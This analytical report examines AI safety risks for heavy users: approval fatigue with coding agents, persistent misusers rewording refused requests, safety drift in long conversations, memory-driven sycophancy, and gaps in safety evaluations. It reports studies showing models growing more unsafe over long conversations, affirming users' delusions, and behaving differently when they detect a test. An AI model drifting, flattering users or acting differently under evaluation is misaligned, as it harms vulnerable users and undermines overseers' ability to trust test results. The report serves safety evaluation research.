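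People who hand over more work to an agent may still use it carefully. In the study of expertise, a model rated how well each user understood the task. Experts' prompts each led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for novices, and experts' sessions were roughly twice as likely to end in verified success. When something went wrong, novices gave up on 19% of sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Success doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent can finish the job and still expose a password. Even so, these results cast doubt on the assumption that the people who delegate most are the most likely to have an accident.

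Manual approval is also a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

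The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than someone whose own database was in danger. But the decline over a session is direct evidence that long use can raise risk by reducing the person's attention, even if the model stays equally safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered their agents more demanding to monitor were more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand.

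Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and people who chose the automated check may have differed from those who did not. Anthropic gives no rate of harm for the sessions that start with permission checks bypassed altogether, which are about a quarter of interactive sessions.

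It is therefore impossible to calculate the share of accidents that occur among the heaviest delegators. That share could be large simply because their agents take more actions. A developer whose agent takes ten times as many actions as a colleague's, with half the chance of an accident on each, can expect five times as many accidents. However, only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of agent activity appeared irreversible, and actions that combined high risk with high autonomy were rare, so many heavy users may never have a serious accident.

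### Accounts that misuse models persistently

Developers publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for activities such as fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. A small number of people probably cause most of this harm, because most users never attempt such activities. But the reports cover only cases that a developer detected and decided to describe, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of misuse comes from a given share of accounts.

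Usage data has not shown whether severe harm is concentrated among the heaviest users. Anthropic examined individual agent actions on its public service for businesses and software developers, but could not link them into longer sequences. It also suspects that many of the riskiest actions, such as apparent data theft, were safety tests. For both reasons, counting these actions would not identify the people who persistently misuse the model.

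The people who do the most damage aren't necessarily the heaviest users. A fraudster might need a chatbot for only one good template letter, which could then go to thousands of victims. For this group, persistence is a more useful measure than total use. If a model wrongly helps with 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks once has a 1% chance of getting help, while someone who rewords the request 200 times has about an 87% chance. A test that sends each request only once would not detect this difference.

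Persistent misusers also have a reason to avoid looking like heavy users. Someone who expects to lose an account can open another, and a group that spreads its requests over fifty accounts will appear in the records as fifty light users.

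## How model behaviour changes over long conversations and with memory

The estimate that someone who rewords a harmful request 200 times has an 87% chance of success assumes that the model is equally likely to comply each time. If premise 3 is right that models become less safe in long conversations or when they have memories of the user, the true chance is higher. Researchers have found this decline in safety in some models and some kinds of reply, but not in others.

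### Exposure and drift

Long use can be dangerous even if the model's behaviour never changes. If each risky turn has the same small chance *p* of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over 10 turns and 39% over 5,000. A person who has 50 risky turns a day would reach 5,000 in just over three months. This increase comes from exposure alone, and it affects heavy users of every imperfect model.

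Drift raises *p*, the chance that a given reply is unsafe, as a conversation goes on. Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000 for the first 100 turns and 1 in 1,000 after that. A 500-turn conversation then has a 34% chance of containing an unsafe reply, compared with 5% if *p* had stayed at 1 in 10,000.

A developer can measure exposure with short tests. If 30,000 separate risky messages produce no unsafe reply, *p* is very probably below 1 in 10,000, and the developer can use the formula to calculate the risk for any number of turns. But a ten-turn test would give the same result for both models in the example. Even a million repetitions wouldn't show how either model behaves at turn 300, because the test covers only the first ten turns.

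### Measurements of drift

In its statement of 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. OpenAI had an incentive to play this problem down, so the statement is good evidence that ChatGPT had it. But the statement does not give failure rates or specify how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears.

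Salmani and Lewis measured the rates in three smaller models in September 2026. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim, and another copy of the same model replied as the chatbot. The aim concerned either specialised medical advice or building weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 paths by the chatbot's sixth reply. They repeated this with ten random seeds, the starting values that make a model's output vary. For long conversations, they ran 50 conversations with each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 for every combination of model and aim. Depth in the study is the number of messages from both sides, so "depth 101" is the chatbot's 51st reply.

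| Model and aim | Unsafe at reply 1 | Unsafe at reply 6 | Unsafe at reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

The table shows the chance that a single reply is unsafe at each point, so the larger number of replies in a long conversation can't explain this increase. Roughly 70% of the increase had happened by the sixth reply. A multi-turn test of ordinary length would have detected most of it but missed a further 16 to 23 percentage points.

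The simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, but the model's replies kept getting worse, so more explicit requests are unlikely to be the cause. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute this to length alone, because the number of requests and the model's earlier concessions also increase as a conversation gets longer. They also warn that hostile messages earlier in a conversation may influence the grader.

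A user who never gives up on a harmful aim resembles a persistent misuser much more than a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night. The best evidence about the lonely user comes from *DelusionEval*, which Moore and colleagues built from 18 harmed users' conversations. It is a replay test, in which a model continues a real conversation from a given point. The researchers grade the reply and discard it, and the next test item continues with what the original chatbot wrote.

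The main test gives the model up to 20 messages of history. A separate experiment added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with the short history and in 41.1% with 350 more messages (about 175 turns).

This increase is worrying but imprecise, because the self-harm items came from only six people. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could contribute to the second figure, so the two figures may come partly from different conversations. However, the researchers deliberately chose excerpts that made sense without the earlier messages, which may have made the effect of those messages look smaller.

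Failing to discourage self-harm is also different from encouraging it. In the main test, none of GPT-5.4's replies facilitated self-harm. The model drifted mostly by leaving out something a person in danger needed to hear, which a grader who looked only for forbidden content would have missed.

### Why a model might drift

One possible cause is that models stay consistent with their own earlier replies. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, and if a thread already contains 40 replies agreeing that the user has discovered a new law of physics, another agreement is a very plausible continuation.

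In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's previous reply affects its next one. They asked models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing or agreeing with the user. They then added the probability that the behaviour continues after a reply that showed it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that did not. If the previous reply made no difference, the sum would be 1. Across three open models, the sum averaged 1.31, and for refusals it was almost 1.6.

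Some of this persistence probably came from the questions, since a model that refuses one question is likely to refuse a similar one. To control for this, the researchers also held the question fixed in one model and varied only the conversation before it. The sum was then only 1.05 to 1.17 for refusals and 1.13 to 1.20 for sycophancy. The previous reply seems to matter, but much less for refusals than the first result suggests.

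If only the previous reply matters, this kind of persistence can't explain a decline that continues for 50 replies. Each reply's influence would be multiplied by the sum minus 1 at every turn, so even with a sum of 1.57, less than 1% of that influence would be left after ten turns. Unsafe replies would come in clusters, but their overall rate would soon level off. For the decline to continue, the effects of earlier replies would have to add up over a longer stretch. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had some influence, though less than the latest one.

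Moore and colleagues provide another check. They fitted the equation

chance of a behaviour = *a* + *b* × (extra messages ÷ 100) + *c* × (share of the chatbot's earlier replies that showed the behaviour).

Every 100 extra messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common, replies expressing romance, friendship or a unique bond about 6 points more common, and replies that discouraged harm about 4 points less common. If consistency were the whole explanation, *b* would be about zero. The equation is only a rough description, but it suggests that something besides the model's earlier replies contributes to drift.

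Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran small tests on Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models with simulated users. The models affirmed delusional claims during a conversation but criticised the same claims when shown them in isolation. Telling a model to be honest worked for a few turns before the model went back to agreeing. Dozens of earlier agreements may outweigh one correction, but Luthra did not test this.

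Early instructions may also lose influence. A 1,000-word system prompt is half of the text when the rest of the conversation reaches 1,000 words, but only 1% when it reaches 99,000. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2024 result in which Llama 2 drifted from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. Llama 2 is an old model, and chatbots may behave differently with a person than with each other.

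*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for such drift in three newer open models by measuring how closely their internal activity matched that of their usual assistant character. All three moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. Llama stayed closest to its usual character in writing tasks. The fading of early instructions can be only part of the explanation, because if they simply faded with length, the subject would make little difference. The results also give safety teams a reason to test long conversations on the subjects that worry them, since a model that stays steady through a long writing task may still drift with a user who regularly asks whether it is conscious.

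As a conversation gets longer, it also contains more of the user's own beliefs. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students to use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and asked them to explain political topics. The explanations reflected a participant's views more strongly only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. This is fairly direct evidence that what users reveal about their beliefs affects the replies.

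Other things in a long conversation matter besides beliefs. When the researchers asked five models for personal advice, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more likely to agree too readily if it had the participant's real conversation, and 15% more likely if it had an invented conversation unrelated to the participant.

Delusional content in a user's messages can make a model's replies much less safe. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared simulated conversations in which a user was distressed with matching ones in which the user was also delusional. When smaller open models validated the user's feelings, 73–81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28–38% when the user was only distressed. The models could identify the distress when asked directly, but they often failed to act on it. When the distress was mild, however, delusional content made the models as a group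 more likely to intervene.

Finally, sycophancy may reinforce itself by strengthening the user's beliefs. For example, if a chatbot agrees that a man's neighbours are probably watching him, he might become more certain and say they are following him to work, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to agree with. The chat logs of harmed users contain this pattern, and the statistical model that fitted them best included influence in both directions between user and chatbot.

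Replay tests can't show whether a newer model would start such a spiral, because the user's messages are already written. Moore and colleagues found no detectable effect of extra messages on sycophancy, but their equation already adjusts for earlier sycophantic replies. If sycophantic replies lead to more of them, that adjustment would hide most of the effect. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead simulated a user who gradually becomes psychotic over a long exchange. Harm came more from repeated agreement than from any single reply. Models behaved differently as the exchange went on, so the spiral is not inevitable.

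### Whether newer models hold steady

Some newer models have held steady on particular measures. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 did not become significantly more agreeable when given two weeks of a user's conversation. In *Lost in Delusion*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed much safer than the smaller open models, although Claude was more dismissive of the user. When Moore and colleagues added earlier messages, GPT-5.4 showed no detectable rise in replies that facilitated harm.

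*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested models at the start of a conversation with a delusional user, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had higher risk scores and lower safety scores than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. This supports the idea that whether a model drifts into delusion over a long conversation depends on how developers build and train it.

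A model can also get worse over a long conversation and still be much safer than the one it replaced. With the short history in *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o discouraged self-harm in 30% of its replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 70%, falling to about 59% with 350 extra messages. It endorsed the user's delusion in 1.2% of replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o. A heavy user would be far better off with GPT-5.4, even though its score from short conversations overstates its performance in long ones.

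However, newer models are not always better. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romance, friendship or a unique bond in 27.0% of its replies, about twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. In Luthra's tests, published in November 2026, models still went back to agreeing within a few turns of being corrected.

The evidence therefore supports premise 3 for some models and some behaviours, but not in general. GPT-5.4 became less likely to discourage self-harm but not detectably more likely to help with it, so a single score for "safety in long conversations" could obscure the important change. OpenAI has since published its own scores for long conversations.

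### How memories enter a new conversation

A product builds long-term memory by extracting short notes from a user's conversations, such as "the user is vegetarian". ChatGPT can do this during a conversation, while Claude has done it at the end of a session. When the user starts a new conversation, the product typically adds the notes to the system prompt, so the model receives them with the new question.

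A long thread contains everything both sides wrote, but a memory can leave out the chatbot's doubts and corrections. It might contain only "the user's sister is stealing from him", even if the chatbot had replied that there was no sign of theft. The memory can also affect conversations for months after the original message.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models use such notes. Its 200 items on misplaced memories tested whether a note about one part of a user's life would distort an answer about another, such as a note about schooling affecting a reply about medication. Another 200 tested sycophancy by asking a neutral question when the notes contained a related belief or a claim to expertise. The final 100 tested whether models used memories when they should, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring them all.

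A language model graded each reply from 1 to 5 for the first two groups, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 53% for misplaced memories and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with 4% and 59%.

These rates count an item as failed if any of three replies to it failed. In the published results for a single reply, the medians are about 28% and 87%. GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the sycophancy items with one reply, so if failures were independent, as the exposure formula assumes, it would have failed 74% with three. It actually failed 59%, because it failed repeatedly on some items and hardly ever on others. When failures cluster in this way, fewer users receive at least one unsafe reply than the formula predicts, but those who do tend to receive more of them.

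The memories caused most of the failures. When the researchers replaced them with another user's memories on a smaller set of items, sycophancy failures fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Without memories, five of the models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy items on average, perhaps partly because the grader had access to the memories even when the model did not.

### How far the test resembles real memories

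*PersistBench* has some realistic features. Each invented user has 4 to 16 memories, 10 on average, which the researchers placed in a system prompt modelled on ChatGPT's. A human reviewer checked every item and discarded any that seemed implausible. The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the questions or put them at the end of three- to five-turn conversations.

But the 97% is a failure rate on test items selected to make models fail, so it does not show how often memory makes real conversations sycophantic. The researchers used a search program that wrote many variations of each item and favoured the ones that made three models fail. They then tested the best candidates on models outside that search. Of 660 sycophancy candidates, 200 reached the final test. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate depends heavily on how hard the researchers searched.

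Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that their sycophancy items approximate the risk in real use, but that is hard to accept without knowing how often real users' stored memories conflict with a neutral question. Someone whose memories contain a favourite football team and a nut allergy may go months without such a conflict, while someone who has spent a year discussing a conspiracy with a chatbot could have one every day. The researchers acknowledge that real histories are larger and messier than their invented ones.

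The study by Jain and colleagues used more realistic memory profiles, drawn from the participants' own conversations. With them, overly agreeable personal advice became 45% more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The two studies measure sycophancy differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but these results suggest a real problem that varies widely between models. Jain and colleagues' participants were students who used a chatbot for two weeks, so the results may understate what happens after a year of heavy use.

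*PersistBench* supplies ready-made memories, so it does not capture mistakes that a product makes when writing them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this memory-writing step with three commercial memory systems. They generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then later asked the model a question on the same subject. They counted how often the model adopted the user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

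On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes from a memory system called Mem0. Those notes averaged 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The notes often kept the user's mistake and dropped the correction. With Mem0, whether the chatbot had supported or disputed the mistaken view made almost no difference, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. People with delusions are unlikely to make such an admission, so even if a chatbot repeatedly challenges a delusion, the next conversation might still begin with a note that records it as fact.

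The test used artificial conversations of at most four turns. The three systems are products that developers can add to their own chatbots, and the results may not apply to the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem in one system by including the chatbot's side of the conversation or storing a summary of the whole exchange.

Using fewer memories can leave out ones that would help. When Pulipaka and colleagues included only the memories most similar to the user's question, the strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on items where a memory would have helped from 20% to 97%. For someone at risk, the missing memory could be the most important one, which is why OpenAI uses safety summaries to carry earlier warning signs into later conversations.

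## What current safety evaluations contain

Premise 4 is that safety evaluations contain little of the long, repeated use typical of heavy users. Since October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results that count against a simple version of this claim. OpenAI has tested long conversations and groups of linked ones, and Anthropic has tested whether Claude can recover in real conversations that had already gone badly. However, when they describe these tests, the companies rarely give the number of turns and do not mention ordinary long-term memory.

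### How long a "long" conversation is

Testers call conversations of very different lengths "long". Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on Mpathic's suicide benchmark, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays. Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation. Each role play had 10 to 15 turns, whereas the longest conversation in the logs of the 19 harmed users had about 2,500.

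Even so, 10 to 15 turns were enough to expose failures. A fairly short test can therefore give an early warning, as it would have for the models Salmani and Lewis studied.

The non-profit Transluce published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers, or about four for each pairing. The conversations contain just over a million messages, an average of about 20 messages, or ten turns, each.

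Transluce went to unusual lengths to make its simulated users realistic. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, though not the chats themselves. A week of chats can show how people in crisis write and how long they keep a conversation going, but very little about how a person's exchanges with a chatbot change over six months.

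The newest models in the test reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement at around ten turns, but given the evidence on drift, the same figures may not hold at 300 turns.

Anthropic uses longer conversations in what it calls an automated behavioural audit. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model being tested over dozens of exchanges, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic does not state how many turns its multi-turn tests on suicide and other risks contain, and OpenAI does not state how many its long conversations contain, so outsiders can't tell whether a long conversation has 15 turns or 1,500.

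The table compares tests by the features that matter most for heavy users. A dash means the tester's description does not specify the feature.

| Test | Length | Linked conversations | Long-term memory | User | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single messages | 1 turn | None | None | Invented | One reply |
| Anthropic, multi-turn | — | — | — | Invented, played by Claude | Whole conversation |
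| Anthropic, behavioural audit | Dozens of turns | — | — | Invented, played by Claude | Whole conversation |
| Anthropic, replay test | — | — | — | Real | Claude's continuation |
| OpenAI, long conversations (2025) | "Long" | — | — | Based on real scenarios | — |
| OpenAI, across conversations (2026) | — | Several | Safety summaries | Invented | Whether the reply is the intended safe one |
| Transluce | About 10 turns on average | — | — | Invented, using patterns from real use | Conversation, for 14 behaviours |
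| Mpathic | 10–15 turns | — | — | Invented by clinicians | — |
| *DelusionEval* | Up to 10 turns of history, or about 200 in a separate experiment | — | — | Real | One reply |
| *PersistBench* | 1 turn, or 3–5 in one variant | None | 4–16 ready-made notes | Invented | One reply |

Most features of heavy use appear in the table, but in separate tests. *PersistBench* has memory and hardly any conversation, while *DelusionEval* has long stretches of real conversation. A developer can't simply add the results together, because the features may affect each other. A saved note that records a delusion as fact might do little damage in a first reply but a great deal after 100 turns of agreement. Finding out would require testing memory and long conversations together.

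### Whether a model can recover

Anthropic's December 2025 results show how much the choice of test can matter. They cover Claude Opus 4.5 (then its newest large model), two smaller models of the same generation, and the older Opus 4.1.

In a replay test, Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared through the feedback button, and asked a newer Claude model to continue them from the middle. Older models had written the earlier replies, some of which were poor. Changing direction is hard for the newer model because it tends to stay consistent with those replies.

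Anthropic ran a second replay test on a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. The table gives the share of appropriate responses in each test.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations on the same subject | 56% | 78% | — | 86% |
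| Replay of troubled conversations | 36% | 73% | — | 91% |
| Replay of possibly sycophantic conversations | — | 16.5% | 37% | 10% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by 1.4 percentage points on single messages, 30 points in multi-turn conversations, and 55 points in the replay of troubled conversations. A developer who tested only single messages would have seen almost no sign that the older model was much worse at recovering. This is some of the best evidence that short tests can miss important differences, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because the tests also use different conversations and standards.

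The sycophancy results are harder to interpret. In the simulated audits, all three newer models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the replayed conversations.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. But Haiku 4.5 appropriately corrected course in 37% of them, so presumably at least that share needed correction, and Opus 4.5 corrected course in only about a quarter as many. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

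When a developer replaces the model behind a product, the new model has to continue existing conversations that contain the old model's mistakes. A replay test recreates this situation, so it is less artificial for heavy users than it may look. A thread that has been open for months can contain hundreds of the old model's replies, while a new chat contains none. The heaviest users may therefore benefit least from an upgrade until they open a new thread.

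The test used only conversations from people who pressed the feedback button, and Anthropic doesn't say how long those conversations were. Anthropic also warns that the result doesn't show how well Claude would handle a conversation from the start. A high score is reassuring about one reply at a difficult point in a conversation, but the test ends after that reply, so it doesn't show how Claude would respond if the person insisted.

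### Warning signs in separate conversations

OpenAI's tests from May 2026 come closest to how many people use a chatbot over several days. For example, a man might write on Monday that he has been giving away his belongings and finally feels calm, then ask in a new thread on Thursday whether his medication is dangerous with alcohol. That question is routine for a pharmacist, and is alarming only to someone who also knows what he wrote on Monday.

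Safety summaries are meant to supply that knowledge. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write one, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to act on the summaries, for instance by withholding dangerous details or trying to calm the situation.

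OpenAI tested these changes in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the warning signs came earlier in the same long conversation, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When they came in other conversations, the performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

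OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the changes. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would still be dreadful, or from 60% to 90%. But the figures do set a limit on how good the earlier performance can have been. If the rate of safe responses was *b* and it rose by a fraction *g*, the new rate is *b*(1 + *g*). Since this can't exceed 100%,

*b* ≤ 1 / (1 + *g*).

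With *g* = 0.5, the earlier rate was at most 67%, so before the update the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm scenarios. For harm to others in long conversations, the earlier rate was at most 86%. Across conversations, it was at most 72% for suicide and self-harm and 66% for harm to others. If OpenAI meant the improvements as percentage points, all four limits are lower.

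These limits seem to conflict with OpenAI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations. The estimate came from a new test based on real scenarios that OpenAI had selected because models were likely to fail them.

The difference probably lies in what the users asked for. OpenAI says that in its October evaluation of long conversations, people asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. In May, the danger of a request depended on something the user had written earlier. A model can refuse every open request for instructions at turn 200 and still miss the danger when the man asks about alcohol. A single figure for "reliability in long conversations" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also explains what made the conversations dangerous.

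OpenAI checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most summaries had a trivial error, or that 78% were perfect and 22% scored only 2. The difference matters because an inaccurate summary can affect later conversations. For example, a novelist who researched an overdose for a chapter might get cautious replies about her own prescriptions.

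In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the safeguard rarely interferes with ordinary use, but an average over everyday chats would not reveal problems that affected only a few novelists.

The tests also cover only how remembered history can protect users. Ordinary memory may contain a user's theories, grievances and pet name for the chatbot, and *PersistBench* suggests that such notes can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI's cross-conversation test does not measure that risk. The summaries also expire, so they may not help someone who asks a question months after showing warning signs.

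### What the newest system cards add

OpenAI has since included related tests in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a major new model released in September 2026. The tests used conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. OpenAI ran them with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. Astra made significant gains on every set of conversations. The assessment therefore went beyond isolated messages, although the number of turns and of linked conversations remains unclear.

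Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, covers suicide and self-harm more narrowly. It reports only single-turn and multi-turn tests and omits the replay test from December 2025, which had distinguished between Anthropic's models better than any other test.

Without a system prompt, Anthropic's five most recent models at that point scored between 98.8% and 99.7% on single messages about suicide and self-harm, but between 54% and 69% in multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn scores have margins of error of 9 to 14 points, so they can't reliably rank the models. Opus 4.5 had earlier scored 86%, but Anthropic regularly updates its evaluations, so the lower scores don't prove that Claude has become worse.

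In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to claude.ai's system prompt had largely fixed the problem. In late September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to Opus 5's.

Anthropic's reliance on the system prompt may be a weakness for heavy users, because early instructions may lose influence as a conversation grows. With the system prompt, the four models available on claude.ai scored 90–100% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the test would detect this weakness only if its conversations were long enough. A developer could check by running the same test with the crisis starting at turns 5, 50 and 300.

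OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce access to compare their consumer apps with the versions that software developers use. Transluce found that, apart from banners that point to crisis services, models were not generally safer in the apps. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, since the tests and models differ and "generally" allows for exceptions. But nobody should assume a system prompt will close a gap in a particular product until someone has tested that product.

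Anthropic also had policy experts read transcripts from its multi-turn tests on other risks. Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says the model could improve at sustaining a safety judgement through a long conversation. These lapses are evidence for premise 3 and against the strongest version of premise 4, because testers could notice them only in multi-turn tests.

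Anthropic scores each whole conversation as pass or fail, so its results don't show whether a failure came at turn 2 or turn 20. Morrin argues for assessing conversations turn by turn, including when a chatbot first confirms a delusion and whether its safety advice persists. Developers that already grade whole transcripts could record the turn of the first failure with little extra work, and outsiders could then see whether the risk of failure rises over the turns tested.

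Another weakness is the small number of invented users. Anthropic's new test on covert influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations for each. If the suicide test has the same structure, its roughly fifty conversations come from only about five scenarios. Running each scenario a thousand times would make the score more precise but wouldn't add any new kinds of user.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this recognition shaping a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much,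 or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

The audits cover many subjects besides mental health, so the 43% may not apply to conversations with a lonely user. But the figure still weakens the case for relying on simulated users alone. A test could have the right length, memories and subject and still overstate safety if the model behaves better when it detects signs that the user is simulated. Replaying real conversations may reduce this problem because real people wrote the messages.

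### Why developers prefer hard cases

Developers can defend safety tests that don't resemble ordinary use on the grounds that dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so testers would have to read about two million random messages to find 1,000 with such signs. OpenAI instead assembled more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. It chose examples likely to produce bad replies, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare their safety.

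Safety tests do not need to match the proportions of real traffic. If heavy users make up 1% of users, a test can still devote half of its conversations to them, or leave out conversations about recipes and spreadsheets altogether.

But a test that is hard in one way can be easy in another. A first message that asks for a lethal dose is hard because of its subject, but it doesn't test whether the model keeps its judgement after 300 turns with someone it has been praising. The developers' reply justifies tests that overrepresent heavy users, not tests that leave them out.

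The hard cases in a test also depend on where the developer has looked for failures. If the cases behind the scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came mostly from short conversations, the tests will mostly contain failures that occur in short conversations. A conversation that went wrong over three weeks will be included only if the developer's search can detect problems that develop that slowly.

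OpenAI's figures suggest that improvement on hard test cases is a rough guide to improvement in real use. In October 2025, OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version on challenging conversations, and separately estimated how much the rate of undesired responses had fallen in production. The third column below is calculated from the test scores.

| Subject | Score on the hard test | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
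|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% |

Failures fell both on the test and in real use for every subject, which supports OpenAI's use of hard tests to check whether a model is improving. The two declines were nearly equal for suicide and self-harm, but for the other subjects failures fell considerably more on the test than in real use.

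One possible reason is the way OpenAI chose the cases. A test built from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage, because its successor may fail on different cases. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of conversations, but on different ones. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first would score near zero and the second near 100%, although neither is safer. GPT-5 clearly improved, since failures in real use fell too, but the jump from 27% to 92% exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's estimates for real use may also be wrong, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

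The improvements are smaller again when clinicians judge the responses. They found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though these figures needn't match the others because the comparison is with a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. A 97% score from an automatic grader means the replies met one written standard, and some experienced clinicians would have marked a fair number of them differently.

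OpenAI's warning that these error rates do not represent average traffic must also apply to the heaviest users. If a model fails 8% of hard conversations, its failure rate for someone who writes to it for six hours a day could be far lower, because most of those messages are harmless, or it could be higher late in a very long thread. A developer cannot determine which from hard tests alone.

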